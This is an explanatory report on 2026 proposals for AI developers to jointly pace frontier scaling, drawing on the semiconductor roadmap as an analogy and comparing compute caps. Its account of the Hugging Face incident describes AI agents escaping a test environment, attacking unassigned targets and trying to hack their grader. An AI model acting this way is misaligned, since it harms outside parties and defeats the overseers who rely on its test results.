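# Agreements among AI developers to limit the pace of frontier scaling

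## What pacing the frontier means and who has asked for it

Pacing the frontier means deliberately advancing the most capable AI more slowly than competition between companies would drive it, without stopping progress. The frontier is the highest level of capability anyone has reached, and a frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near it. In 2026 these companies included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). In July more than a thousand of their employees asked the US government to help build the tools for a coordinated slowdown. In September the leaders of four of the companies endorsed a slower pace. Both groups wanted the companies to slow down together because a company that slows down alone expects its rivals to overtake it.

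### What makes models more capable

An AI model is a very large mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers inside it. Training changes those numbers a little at a time until the model predicts text well or completes tasks. Every change costs arithmetic, and training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into a model. Developers care about it because of an empirical regularity that researchers call scaling laws: as a developer multiplies training compute, along with data and model size, the model's prediction error falls along a fairly smooth curve. Practical abilities tend to improve with it. Over just four years, according to Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, models went from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. (Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, and much of this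 story runs through his essays.)

Models also become more capable through algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach the same capability with less compute. Suppose a developer uses four times as much training compute as last year, and its researchers find methods that need only a third of the compute for the same result. Its effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress, has grown by a factor of 4 × 3 = 12. A rule that froze training compute would not limit the threefold gain from better methods.

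Researchers find better methods mostly by experiment. They train many small models to see which ideas work before they risk a large run, and these experiments use a great deal of computing power. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example of a disclosure a developer might make, in which 64% of computing capacity goes to capabilities R&D (the research, experiments and training that make models more capable), 19% to serving customers and 4% to other research, such as safety. A developer with a similar allocation could slow its research considerably and still serve all its customers.

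The newest input is AI itself. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing much of the work of building their successors, so that progress speeds itself up. To continue the example, suppose AI assistance doubles the speed of research. Researchers then make two years of progress in method in one, a ninefold gain (3 × 3), and effective compute grows 36-fold instead of 12-fold. The resulting models are better assistants, so progress may be faster still the following year. But experiments need compute as well as ideas, so a shortage of chips can hold research back however many ideas the models supply.

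People use the term "recursive self-improvement" loosely, which makes it hard to tell whether they disagree. In June 2026 Anthropic defined it as a system being able to design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and stressed that no such system existed yet, according to *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026). By September Amodei was writing that recursive self-improvement had started to happen across the industry. The two statements are compatible if recursive self-improvement is a spectrum, which is how Amodei treats it in a passage that Lifland (2026) quotes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. At one end, models write code for filtering training data. At the other, which Amodei calls "full RSI", a model builds its successor, and that one builds the next, without any human intervention or understanding.

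### Four proposals that people confuse

"Slowing down AI" can mean a pause, a pace limit, a ceiling on capability, or one company holding back by itself. To illustrate the differences with invented numbers, suppose effective compute at the frontier is 1 today and would grow tenfold a year if nobody held back.

| | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restraint | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
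| Six-month pause, then full speed | 3 | 32 | 316 |
| Pace limit: threefold growth a year | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| Ceiling at 20 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| One developer alone grows threefold a year | 10 (its own models: 3) | 100 (9) | 1,000 (27) |

A pause completely stops some kind of training or release for a time. In this row, it delays progress by six months, and the delay is still exactly six months three years later. Even this figure is generous, because it is based on all development stopping. If developers halt only their large training runs, their researchers keep experimenting and resume with better methods.

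Under a pace limit, the delay keeps growing. If growth is limited to threefold a year, the frontier takes a little over two years to reach the level that unrestrained growth reaches in one. After the first year, the pause and the pace limit look almost the same in the table, which may be part of why people confuse them.

A ceiling has no effect until developers come close to it, and then it limits them for as long as it is in force. Whoever sets it has to decide in advance where the danger begins. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Casar have proposed something of this kind, a ban on artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. 龙's *Anthropic CEO谈放缓AI研发*, a Chinese-language account of a CBS interview with Amodei, lists the penalties as up to 20 years in prison and a corporate "death penalty". Amodei rejected the ban in that interview because it would give up AI's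 medical benefits.

The bottom row differs in who slows down. The fastest developer sets the frontier, so one company's restraint doesn't slow the frontier unless that company is in the lead or its rivals follow its example.

### From the 2023 letter to the July 2026 statement

Calls for a coordinated slowdown predate the use of the term "pacing". In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio signed it, but no leading developer stopped.

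In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explains why he thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023. He questioned what anyone would do with the extra months. Models then could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception or serious cyberattacks, so researchers had almost nothing to study. He compares it to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He calls current models, by contrast, an almost endless "gold mine of insight" into what goes right and wrong in building AI.

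This is a good argument about alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers intend, but a weaker one against the letter as a whole. The signatories also wanted the six months for writing shared safety protocols and speeding up work on governance, and neither requires dangerous models to examine. Three years later, industry employees wrote that the world still lacked the governance tools for a slowdown.

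In 2026 the developers' own disclosures changed the discussion. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* has the sequence. On April 7 Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. On June 4 the company disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code, and became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated "pause" mechanism. That call came at the end of the essay on recursive self-improvement. (Anthropic was asking for a mechanism, an option to hold in reserve. In November Amodei described actually stopping or pausing AI development as infeasible and undesirable.)

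On July 21 OpenAI reported that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into outside companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause training. He later told a podcast that developers might have to pace AI so that society had time to harden itself against new capabilities.

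*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement of three short paragraphs by employees of frontier AI companies, appeared one week after that disclosure. They write that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them, and that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down unilaterally. Their only request is for the US government to support international work on the technical means and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research. The statement neither asks any company to slow down now nor specifies a pace.

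The site listed 1,171 signatories soon after publication, and Fist and Khan, in *should we pace ai self improvement*, later put the number above 1,300. The signatories included Amodei and several of Anthropic's other co-founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta's AI division and Thinking Machines, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organize the statement, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording.

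The signatories agreed on much less than the list suggests. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that survival depends on coordinating to slow it. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* collects comments from people who were far less sure. Danny Sawyer of Google considers deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but he signed because he thinks a planned approach is better than a panicked one. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI is unsure what form the tools should take and hopes they will not sprawl. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted developers to start designing mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they did not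 want a pause. The thousand-odd names are therefore good evidence that people inside the industry want the option of slowing down, but poor evidence that they think it is time to use it.

### Amodei's essay of September 12

Amodei's essay appeared days after an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a public warning that AI might kill everyone by the end of the decade. Amodei wrote that developers must now improve their models' capabilities more slowly, and he gave two reasons for changing his mind.

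One was the speed of AI progress. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, chiefly because it was increasingly able to help build the next generation of AI. The other was the attack on Hugging Face. The agents involved had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective", attacking targets nobody had given them and trying to hack into the system that graded their work. The damage was small, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He also refused to treat the episode as one company's failure, since Anthropic and others had had similar, less severe incidents.

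The two reasons support somewhat different remedies. If the problem is that AI speeds up AI research, slowing that research addresses it directly. The Hugging Face attack is mainly evidence of bad alignment and weak containment, and a developer could respond with better safeguards without slowing down. The attack supports pacing only if safeguards take more time than fast progress allows. Amodei believes they do, and that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment.

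His plan has three steps:

1. *Embedded evaluators.* Each frontier developer gives outside assessors lasting, employee-like access, so that they can verify its safety practices and report incidents.
2. *Democratic coordination.* Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. *Global coordination.* The US and other democracies seek agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

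Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators whatever its rivals did, and asked governments to require the same of other developers. It could only request the two kinds of coordination, because it could not achieve either one alone.

In his CBS interview the next day, as 龙 reports it, Amodei said he wanted several companies to accept evaluators and then work out joint safety standards for releases, and perhaps standards for the pace of releases, with government taking part. When the interviewer asked whether inspectors could keep up with such fast-moving technology, he replied that inspectors could tell developers what speed they could keep up with, which might help set an upper limit. Amodei wrote that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

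The global step follows from a limit in Amodei's proposal. He wrote that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over China allows, because unpaced Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. When he restated the plan in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the global step had become American talks with China on AI safety, combined with continued export controls.

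Three rivals responded to the essay within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Musk, who runs SpaceXAI and had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis, who co-founded and chairs Google DeepMind, wrote at 7 p.m. that the direction was correct and the details needed working through.

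Of these replies, only Altman's included a promise. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes a post in which he called independent evaluators with employee-like access a great idea and said OpenAI would do the same. That matched Anthropic's commitment and went no further. Evaluators can check whether a company keeps to a limit, but as of September 12 nobody had proposed a numerical limit for them to check. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejected the idea of an "AI OPEC", a cartel like that of the oil exporters, according to *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely* (Hoffman, 2026).

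### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture is what happens when companies shape regulation to their own advantage, for instance by backing rules that they can afford and newcomers can't. Critics made this charge within hours of the essay's publication. The most prominent was David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology and was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March 2026. Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down, since they *are* the frontier and could agree not to build superintelligence. But he also told them to stop pretending that the government must suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and to stop demanding an approval process that would override product liability, the law that makes companies pay for harm their products cause, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic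 and OpenAI to slow down*. If they failed to slow down on their own, he wrote, everyone would know that this had been a bid for regulatory capture or an "election-season psyop". He also suggested that someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation, as Hallas (2026) reports in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*.

Others were similarly suspicious, for different reasons. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) argues that existential risk serves as marketing for Anthropic and that the word "frontier" "functions like a moat". *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse, but supports safety talks and proposes a way to structure them. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous, but argues that Anthropic was the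 wrong party to decide how fast everyone should go because it was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf's companion piece, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share offering, and that bank supervisors, Amodei's model for embedded evaluators, are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties.

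The evidence about motive is mixed. Anthropic went ahead with its offering, but in an interview released the same day as the essay, Altman said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. A wish to protect Anthropic's lead also can't explain why senior scientists at Meta and Thinking Machines signed the July statement.

Whether pacing would actually work as a moat depends on whom the rules bind. An approval process that every developer must pass burdens small developers most, while a limit on how fast the leading companies may advance gives everyone behind them time to catch up. Amodei's proposals contain some of each, so one can't judge the charge without seeing the actual rules. Karpf's point about penalties holds either way, because it applies equally to sincere and cynical companies.

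The developers reply to Sacks that it is too risky for any company to slow down alone. Axios describes a prisoner's dilemma in which AI may be safer if everyone slows down together, but whoever slows down alone risks losing the market and perhaps a strategic contest between countries. Experts told Nolan that this is why the companies want neutral, government-backed rules that bind all of them at once and let someone verify that a slowdown is happening.

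Sacks had partly anticipated this by telling two companies to agree. But agreements between competitors to hold back their products draw the closest scrutiny under antitrust law, and by September 20 four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over the alleged slowdown pact, citing the executives' public statements as evidence. A company that accepted the challenge risked losing ground if it slowed down alone and being sued if it slowed down with its rivals.

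A company can slow down slightly on its own, because what it loses depends on how much it slows. On November 30, Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help improve the next one. It also delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, notes that the wait is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require, and that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. Investors evidently did not expect the company to lose much from these steps.

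They were probably right, since the steps would also slow AI progress very little. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimate that if Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later. The six-week delay in pretraining would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. These are medians from a model with wide uncertainty, and the group thinks the second figure is a little too low.

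Lifland also criticizes pacing, but from the opposite side to Sacks. He thinks the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown with China, and resume only if the talks fail, as slowly as the competition allows. He disagrees with Amodei largely about how long alignment will take. Amodei expects an extra year or two to help a great deal, while Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead over China would allow.

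## How the chip industry's roadmap worked, and what an AI version would copy

Companies that want to slow down together first have to know how fast the others plan to go. In the chip industry, which had a similar problem, rival chipmakers and their suppliers met for more than two decades to write a roadmap, a public timetable for the technology they would all need. It helped keep the industry in step with Moore's Law. Although the chipmakers were trying to go faster, their roadmap is an obvious model for an AI agreement.

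### How a forecast became a target

In 1965 Gordon Moore was the research director of Fairchild Semiconductor, which made integrated circuits, or chips, pieces of silicon that each carry many electronic components. He calculated the number of components per chip that made each component cheapest, and found that this number was doubling about every year. He had only five data points, from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965* entry, but he extended the trend to 1975. Ten more years of doubling would take the number from about 64 components to 65,000.

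Ten years later, in *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) attributed much of the growth to denser packing. The lines on the first integrated circuits of 1961 were about 25 micrometers wide, and by 1975 they had narrowed to 5 micrometers. If lines and gaps are both five times narrower, up to 25 times as many components fit in the same area. Moore, who had since co-founded Intel, also lowered his forecast to a doubling about every two years, or 32-fold growth in a decade instead of 1,024-fold.

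"Moore's Law" now usually means this slower rate, but people have used the name for others. Flamm (2009), in *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination*, gives it as a doubling every 18 months, or about 100-fold growth in ten years. Mollick (2006) finds it curious, given the law's track record, that admirers called it "the only stable ruler" companies could rely on. A limit that companies could be guilty of breaking would need a much stricter definition than a rule of thumb does.

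Chipmakers followed Moore's forecast without being ordered to. Flamm, an economist, explains that they expected their competitors to release new products on that schedule, so they planned around it even where another schedule might have been more profitable. A company that fell behind would lose sales, so each tried to keep up, and the forecast came true partly because chipmakers believed it.

*Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (Lécuyer 2020) gives Moore a more active role. Intel could keep to Moore's Law only if other companies developed the necessary materials and machines, so Moore and his associates promoted the law throughout the industry. They then set up the roadmaps to steer the direction and speed of innovation. Lécuyer concludes that Intel's skill in managing the roadmaps helped it dominate the industry until the mid-2010s. This is a concern for anyone who wants to copy the roadmaps,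 because the leading company helped set everyone's pace and profited from it, which resembles Karpf's objection to Amodei's essay.

### Who met and what they published

The roadmaps grew out of American worries about Japan. In 1987 a US Defense Department advisory board warned that American chipmakers were rapidly losing ground. The government responded by paying half of the $200 million annual budget of SEMATECH, a research consortium of US chipmakers. SEMATECH's planners held roadmap workshops from the start, but each covered a single technology, and the consortium turned away foreign companies.

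A broader effort followed in 1992 under the Semiconductor Industry Association, the US chipmakers' trade group. *International Technology Roadmaps* (Spencer and Seidel, 2004) describes how it worked. Eleven working groups each took one part of chipmaking, such as lithography (printing circuit patterns onto silicon), and circulated drafts in advance. That November, about 200 people from companies, universities and government met for three days in Irving, Texas, and Moore chaired the meeting. They alternated between small groups and joint sessions because one group's plans affected another's, as with lithography and wiring, and they settled the remaining issues in open debate.

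Their roadmap covered the next 15 years. These are a few of its targets:

| | 1992 | 1995 | 1998 | 2001 | 2004 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest feature (micrometers) | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Bits per memory chip | 16 million | 64 million | 256 million | 1 billion | 4 billion | 16 billion |
| Cost of processing silicon ($ per cm²) | 4.00 | 3.90 | 3.80 | 3.70 | 3.60 | 3.50 |

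Each column is one generation of manufacturing technology. The organizers also divided the processing cost among the steps and allotted 35% to lithography. For the 1998 generation, that was $1.33 of the $3.80 per square centimeter. A company that made lithography machines could therefore see, six years ahead, how fine a pattern its customers would need and roughly what they could afford to spend on printing it.

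Toolmakers needed that much notice because new lithography machines take years to develop. They also needed other suppliers to be ready at the same time, because a generation of chips requires new machines, materials and measuring instruments, and a machine that is ready two years before the rest has few buyers. Flamm describes how companies used the roadmap to coordinate these dates and to direct research toward likely "showstoppers", the missing pieces that could delay the whole generation.

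Nobody had to follow the roadmap, but many organizations used it to plan. SEMATECH adopted it as its strategic plan, and the US government used it to help set research priorities. The process cost only about $1 million a year, and the organizers shared the results worldwide for free. Almost 300 people attended the workshop for the next edition, in 1994. By the end of the decade, industry associations from the United States, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan were sponsoring an international version. According to Flamm, no other global high-technology industry coordinated the pace of new technology in such detail.

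### Did the roadmap set the pace?

The best evidence that it did comes from the mid-1990s. Chipmakers had been introducing a new generation about every three years. William Spencer, co-author of the account above, took over SEMATECH in 1992 and made it a goal to cut this to two. The 1994 roadmap still had three-year intervals, but the 0.25-micrometer generation arrived a year early, and in the 1997 edition the industry planned to continue at two-year intervals. Prices then fell faster. By Flamm's figures, quality-adjusted microprocessor prices fell about 40% a year from 1991 to 1995 and 62% a year from 1995 to 1999. For memory chips, the annual decline rose from 8% to 48%.

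But prices of simpler parts also began falling faster. The annual price decline for power transistors, which depend much less on the newest manufacturing, went from under 1% to 10%, so something besides the roadmap was lowering prices. Flamm points to fiercer worldwide competition. He estimates that cheaper manufacturing caused about half of the fall in microprocessor prices, and that the move to two-year generations explains between a sixth and a third of that half, or 8–17% of the total. He considers this an underestimate because smaller components also make chips faster. Flamm had a stake in the question, since he had helped devise the government policy of opening SEMATECH to foreign companies. Still, his numbers are modest, and the roadmap probably did speed the industry up somewhat.

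The roadmap's record on slowing down is worse, and it matters more for AI. In 1994 many experts doubted that chipmakers could sustain Moore's Law for another 15 years, but the participants did not agree on what Spencer and Seidel call an "algorithm for slowing" and extended the old trend instead. Research and new factories later became so expensive that companies expected to earn more from a slower cycle, and there were repeated calls for one. The roadmaps of the 2000s showed a return to a three-year cycle in their later years, but chipmakers were still on a two-year cycle when Flamm wrote. His explanation is that a company gains no advantage by slowing down if its rivals also slow down, and may lose a great deal if they don't.

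Chipmakers failed to slow down despite having a shared timetable, regular meetings and a common financial interest in a slower pace, so publishing a slower schedule is unlikely to be enough to slow AI. The episode is weaker evidence against a binding agreement, because nobody inspected chipmakers or penalized those that ran ahead. Chipmakers also may not have tried very hard to slow down, possibly because of antitrust law. A 1980s law gave registered research consortia such as SEMATECH limited antitrust immunity, but an open deal to delay products to raise profits would have been far riskier than joint research.

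Physical limits and rising costs eventually slowed the chip industry, which the roadmap meetings had not done. In 2003 and 2004 processors began to run too hot to get much faster, so designers began putting several on one chip. By 2015 a new factory cost about $14 billion, which few companies could afford. A New York state university absorbed SEMATECH that year. In 2016 the IEEE, an engineering society, started a successor to the international roadmap, and the old one was not updated again.

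The successor roadmap describes the industry more than it drives it. One edition, which opens with the chairman's essay *Semiconductor Crises and Roadmaps Rescues* (Gargini, 2023), has a notice on its cover limiting the document to "technology assessment only". The older international roadmap had a similar notice. One of the successor's targets, a half-pitch of 8 nanometers (half the distance from one line to the next), has slipped from 2028 to 2033, according to *The pace of progress, 4 years later*. The roadmap attributes this partly to chipmakers having found other ways to improve their products, such as better packaging, and having less need to shrink the lines. The expectation of steady progress has outlasted the system that coordinated it. ICLE, a law-and-economics think tank, observes that customers still expect predictable gains "delivered on schedule", which keeps pushing chipmakers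 to improve.

### The "new Moore's Law" for AI

In *OpenAI and Anthropic endorse call for government to "pace" AI progress*, a comment on news coverage of the July 2026 employees' statement, the link-blogger skybrian called it "an attempt to agree on a new Moore's law", but only in the closing sentence and without explanation. No fuller version of the proposal for AI appears to exist.

Other proposals are similar but don't use the name. In its endorsement of the statement, OpenAI anticipates a point at which the world may need to "pace the rate of AI advancement" (reproduced in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). In July, Larsen described to reporters a plan for companies in several countries to scale up slowly toward superintelligence over perhaps a decade, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In a September letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), the lead lawmakers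 behind three state AI safety laws asked developers to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework".

*Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes a post in which Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common "until shared safety bars are established". Unlike a schedule, a safety bar has no date attached. Developers can go ahead as soon as they clear it, but have to wait indefinitely if they never clear it. A schedule is more predictable, but it lets developers advance on the set date even if the safety work has gone badly.

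The new Moore's Law is therefore only a sketch, but the chip roadmap suggests how to fill it in. Suppose frontier developers met every year with outside evaluators and government officials, and published the most that anyone's effective compute could grow in each of the next three years. Each developer would commit to staying within the limit. Working groups would list the safety problems that someone had to solve before each step, much as the chip groups listed missing tools. Here is what they might publish, with invented entries, a starting level of 1 and threefold growth a year:

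| By the end of | Most effective compute allowed | Safety work due before this step |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 3 | Evaluators have access inside every developer |
| Year 2 | 9 | Models repeatedly fail to escape from isolated test environments |
| Year 3 | 27 | Monitors reliably catch models that sabotage research |

The last column is meant to provide some of the benefit of Pachocki's safety bars. If the work in a row were unfinished, the developers would stay at the previous level. Three years is much shorter than the chip roadmap's 15, but the chipmakers of 1992 were extending a trend that had lasted for decades.

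The middle column is meant to change what developers expect of each other. A developer that expects its rival to reach 10 next year has to aim for 10 to keep up, but it can aim for 3 if it trusts the rival to stop there.

### A floor for chips, a ceiling for AI

The chip roadmap in effect set a minimum pace. Chipmakers that fell behind it lost customers, but they were free to move faster, and those that did sold better products sooner. An AI pace limit would forbid developers from getting ahead of the agreed pace.

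Competition enforced the chip roadmap without a separate mechanism, but it would work against an AI limit, since every member could gain by breaking the limit while the others kept to it. Suppose a company reaches 4 in a year when the published figure is 3. A chipmaker that did this would have done well, and its rivals would hurry to catch up. An AI developer would have broken the agreement, but customers would still reward it for having the better product.

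Chipmakers reached the 0.25-micrometer generation a year ahead of their published schedule, and the next edition of the roadmap adopted the faster pace. That was a success because the roadmap set a minimum pace. If the members of an AI agreement revised their schedule in the same way, every violation would become the new limit. They would need a rule against this, perhaps one that lowers a developer's next limit in proportion to its overshoot. For example, if the limit were 3 in the first year and 9 in the second, a developer that reached 4 in the first year would have exceeded its limit by a third, so its second-year limit would fall to 9 ÷ (4/3) = 6.75.

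Common suppliers also helped to keep chipmakers moving at a similar pace. Even a leader like Intel couldn't introduce a new generation until other companies had built the machines for it, and those companies wanted to sell to the whole industry. AI developers share suppliers too, especially of advanced chips, but a developer can also improve its models by finding better methods for the chips it already owns. Chip suppliers also have no commercial reason to sell less, so they would not enforce a limit on their own, though a government could use them to enforce one.

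The chip roadmap also helped increase output, and customers got more computing for their money sooner. A pace limit would give AI customers less capability than competition would have given them in the same year. Whatever the safety benefits, this would make the agreement harder to defend under antitrust law and would often lead customers and investors to side with a developer that wanted to go faster.

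### The parts worth copying

Shared expectations have some value even without enforcement. According to The Decoder, Schulman thought the July statement was valuable mainly because it made people aware that coordination was needed. Flamm likewise concludes from the chip industry's history that expectations, and even political coalitions, can affect the speed of technological change. But a chipmaker that expected its rivals to reach a certain level had a reason to reach at least that level and no reason to stop there. A published AI schedule that developers believed in could make them less afraid of falling behind, but they would still hope to pull ahead.

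The planning benefits of a roadmap carry over better to AI. Data centers and power supplies take years to build, so developers would benefit from knowing how much computing power they could use. But safety researchers, evaluators and network defenders most resemble the toolmakers, because they too have to prepare for a generation of technology before it arrives. In 1994 the lithography group warned the industry that it would eventually have to give up optical methods, and that there was no preferred replacement. An AI roadmap could similarly list unsolved safety problems and the capability level at which each becomes urgent, which would be useful even if no developer accepted a limit.

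The chip industry also had a measure of progress that outsiders could check. Anyone with the right equipment could open a chip that was on sale and measure its features. Effective compute is much harder to observe, because developers keep the records of training compute internally and the gain from better methods is an estimate. A measure can also stop tracking what people care about, as happened when chipmakers found ways to improve their products without narrower lines. Chipmakers had no particular reason to get around the roadmap's measure, but AI developers under a pace limit would, because they could still make any kind of progress that the schedule didn't count.

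## Choosing what to limit and how fast it may grow

A pace limit needs a quantity that outsiders can check and that developers can't keep low while their models keep improving. By December 2026, there were five main candidates. Two restrict computing power, and the others restrict how well a model predicts text, how soon a new model may help build the next, and how far AI may surpass people. Each leaves developers some other way to improve their models, so the choice depends partly on which way they would try next.

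### Training compute per model

Calculating a model's training compute is mostly multiplication. In an example from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, a thousand H100 chips run for two months at 30% of capacity. Each chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so together they perform a little over 10²⁴ operations during the run. A developer knows the figure before it starts training, and a run large enough to matter needs a data center that is hard to hide. Lawmakers already use training compute to decide which models their rules cover. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and the EU's AI Act imposes extra duties above 10²⁵. Neither law caps training compute, but developers could agree on a cap and raise it every year.

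If developers took the "new Moore's Law" literally, the cap would double every two years, or grow 1.41-fold a year. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that, without a cap, frontier training compute could keep growing about fivefold a year for another year or two. After three years at these rates, capped developers would use 2.8 times as much compute to train their largest model as at the start, and uncapped developers 125 times as much.

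Algorithmic progress can offset much of that difference. Suppose it triples what developers get from each operation every year. Effective compute then grows 4.2-fold a year under the cap and 15-fold without it. If AI takes over enough of the research to raise the yearly algorithmic gain from threefold to tenfold, effective compute grows 14-fold a year under the cap, almost matching the earlier uncapped rate.

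| Yearly gain from better methods | Capped, per year | Uncapped, per year | Capped, after 3 years | Uncapped, after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41 | 5 | 2.8 | 125 |
| 1.88 | 2.7 | 9.4 | 19 | 830 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 15 | 76 | 3,375 |
| 10 | 14 | 50 | 2,800 | 125,000 |

The gains of 3 and 10 are assumptions, but the 1.88 comes from an experiment. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency grew by a factor of 44 in six years, or 1.88 a year.

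This figure is probably too low for the frontier, because the largest runs behind it used only 10¹⁹ operations. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that some methods help large models far more than small ones. In his hypothetical example, one design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. This effect slightly favors a compute cap, because capped developers would miss some of the gains that appear only in bigger runs.

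The fivefold figure is also becoming outdated. OpenAI's total computing power was growing only about 2.2-fold a year when Epoch AI made its estimate, so training compute could grow faster than that only by taking a larger share of the chips. Once that share stops rising, uncapped training compute should grow about 2.2-fold a year. With a threefold gain from methods, effective compute would then grow 6.6-fold a year without the cap and 4.2-fold with it, making the cap's benefit much smaller than the table suggests.

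A cap of this kind might do little to slow frontier development. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed in December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. Some of these models advanced the frontier. A cap at California's threshold would not have slowed them. A per-model figure also leaves out the experiments that led to better methods.

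A developer could offset better methods by using less compute. But if methods improved tenfold a year, it would have to cut training compute by 70% every year to hold growth in effective compute to threefold a year. Companies seem unlikely to agree to that while they are building larger data centers, which is a good reason to limit the research itself.

### The share of compute spent on capabilities R&D

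A cap on the share of computing power that goes to capabilities R&D slows the search for better methods as well as the training of large models. Larsen and Dean propose that each developer log every job on its chips, measure the use of different kinds of chip in a common unit and classify the jobs. Anything that makes models more capable would count as capabilities R&D, even if it also made them safer. That covers training, experiments, data preparation and any use of the company's own models to help with these. Customers' conversations would also count if the developer trained on them.

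In their illustration, capabilities R&D falls from 64% of computing power to 19%, while the share serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. They analyze a somewhat stricter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027. They roughly estimate that it would delay the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI-run research speeds itself up and capabilities advance very rapidly, by about a year. They don't think a year is enough, and would use that time to set up a more durable regime.

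The estimate depends heavily on how much researchers, human or AI, could achieve with about a quarter of the chips. If AI became much better at choosing experiments, it would waste fewer of them, and the delay would shrink. The cap should still have some effect, because even very good ideas for training a model have to be tested.

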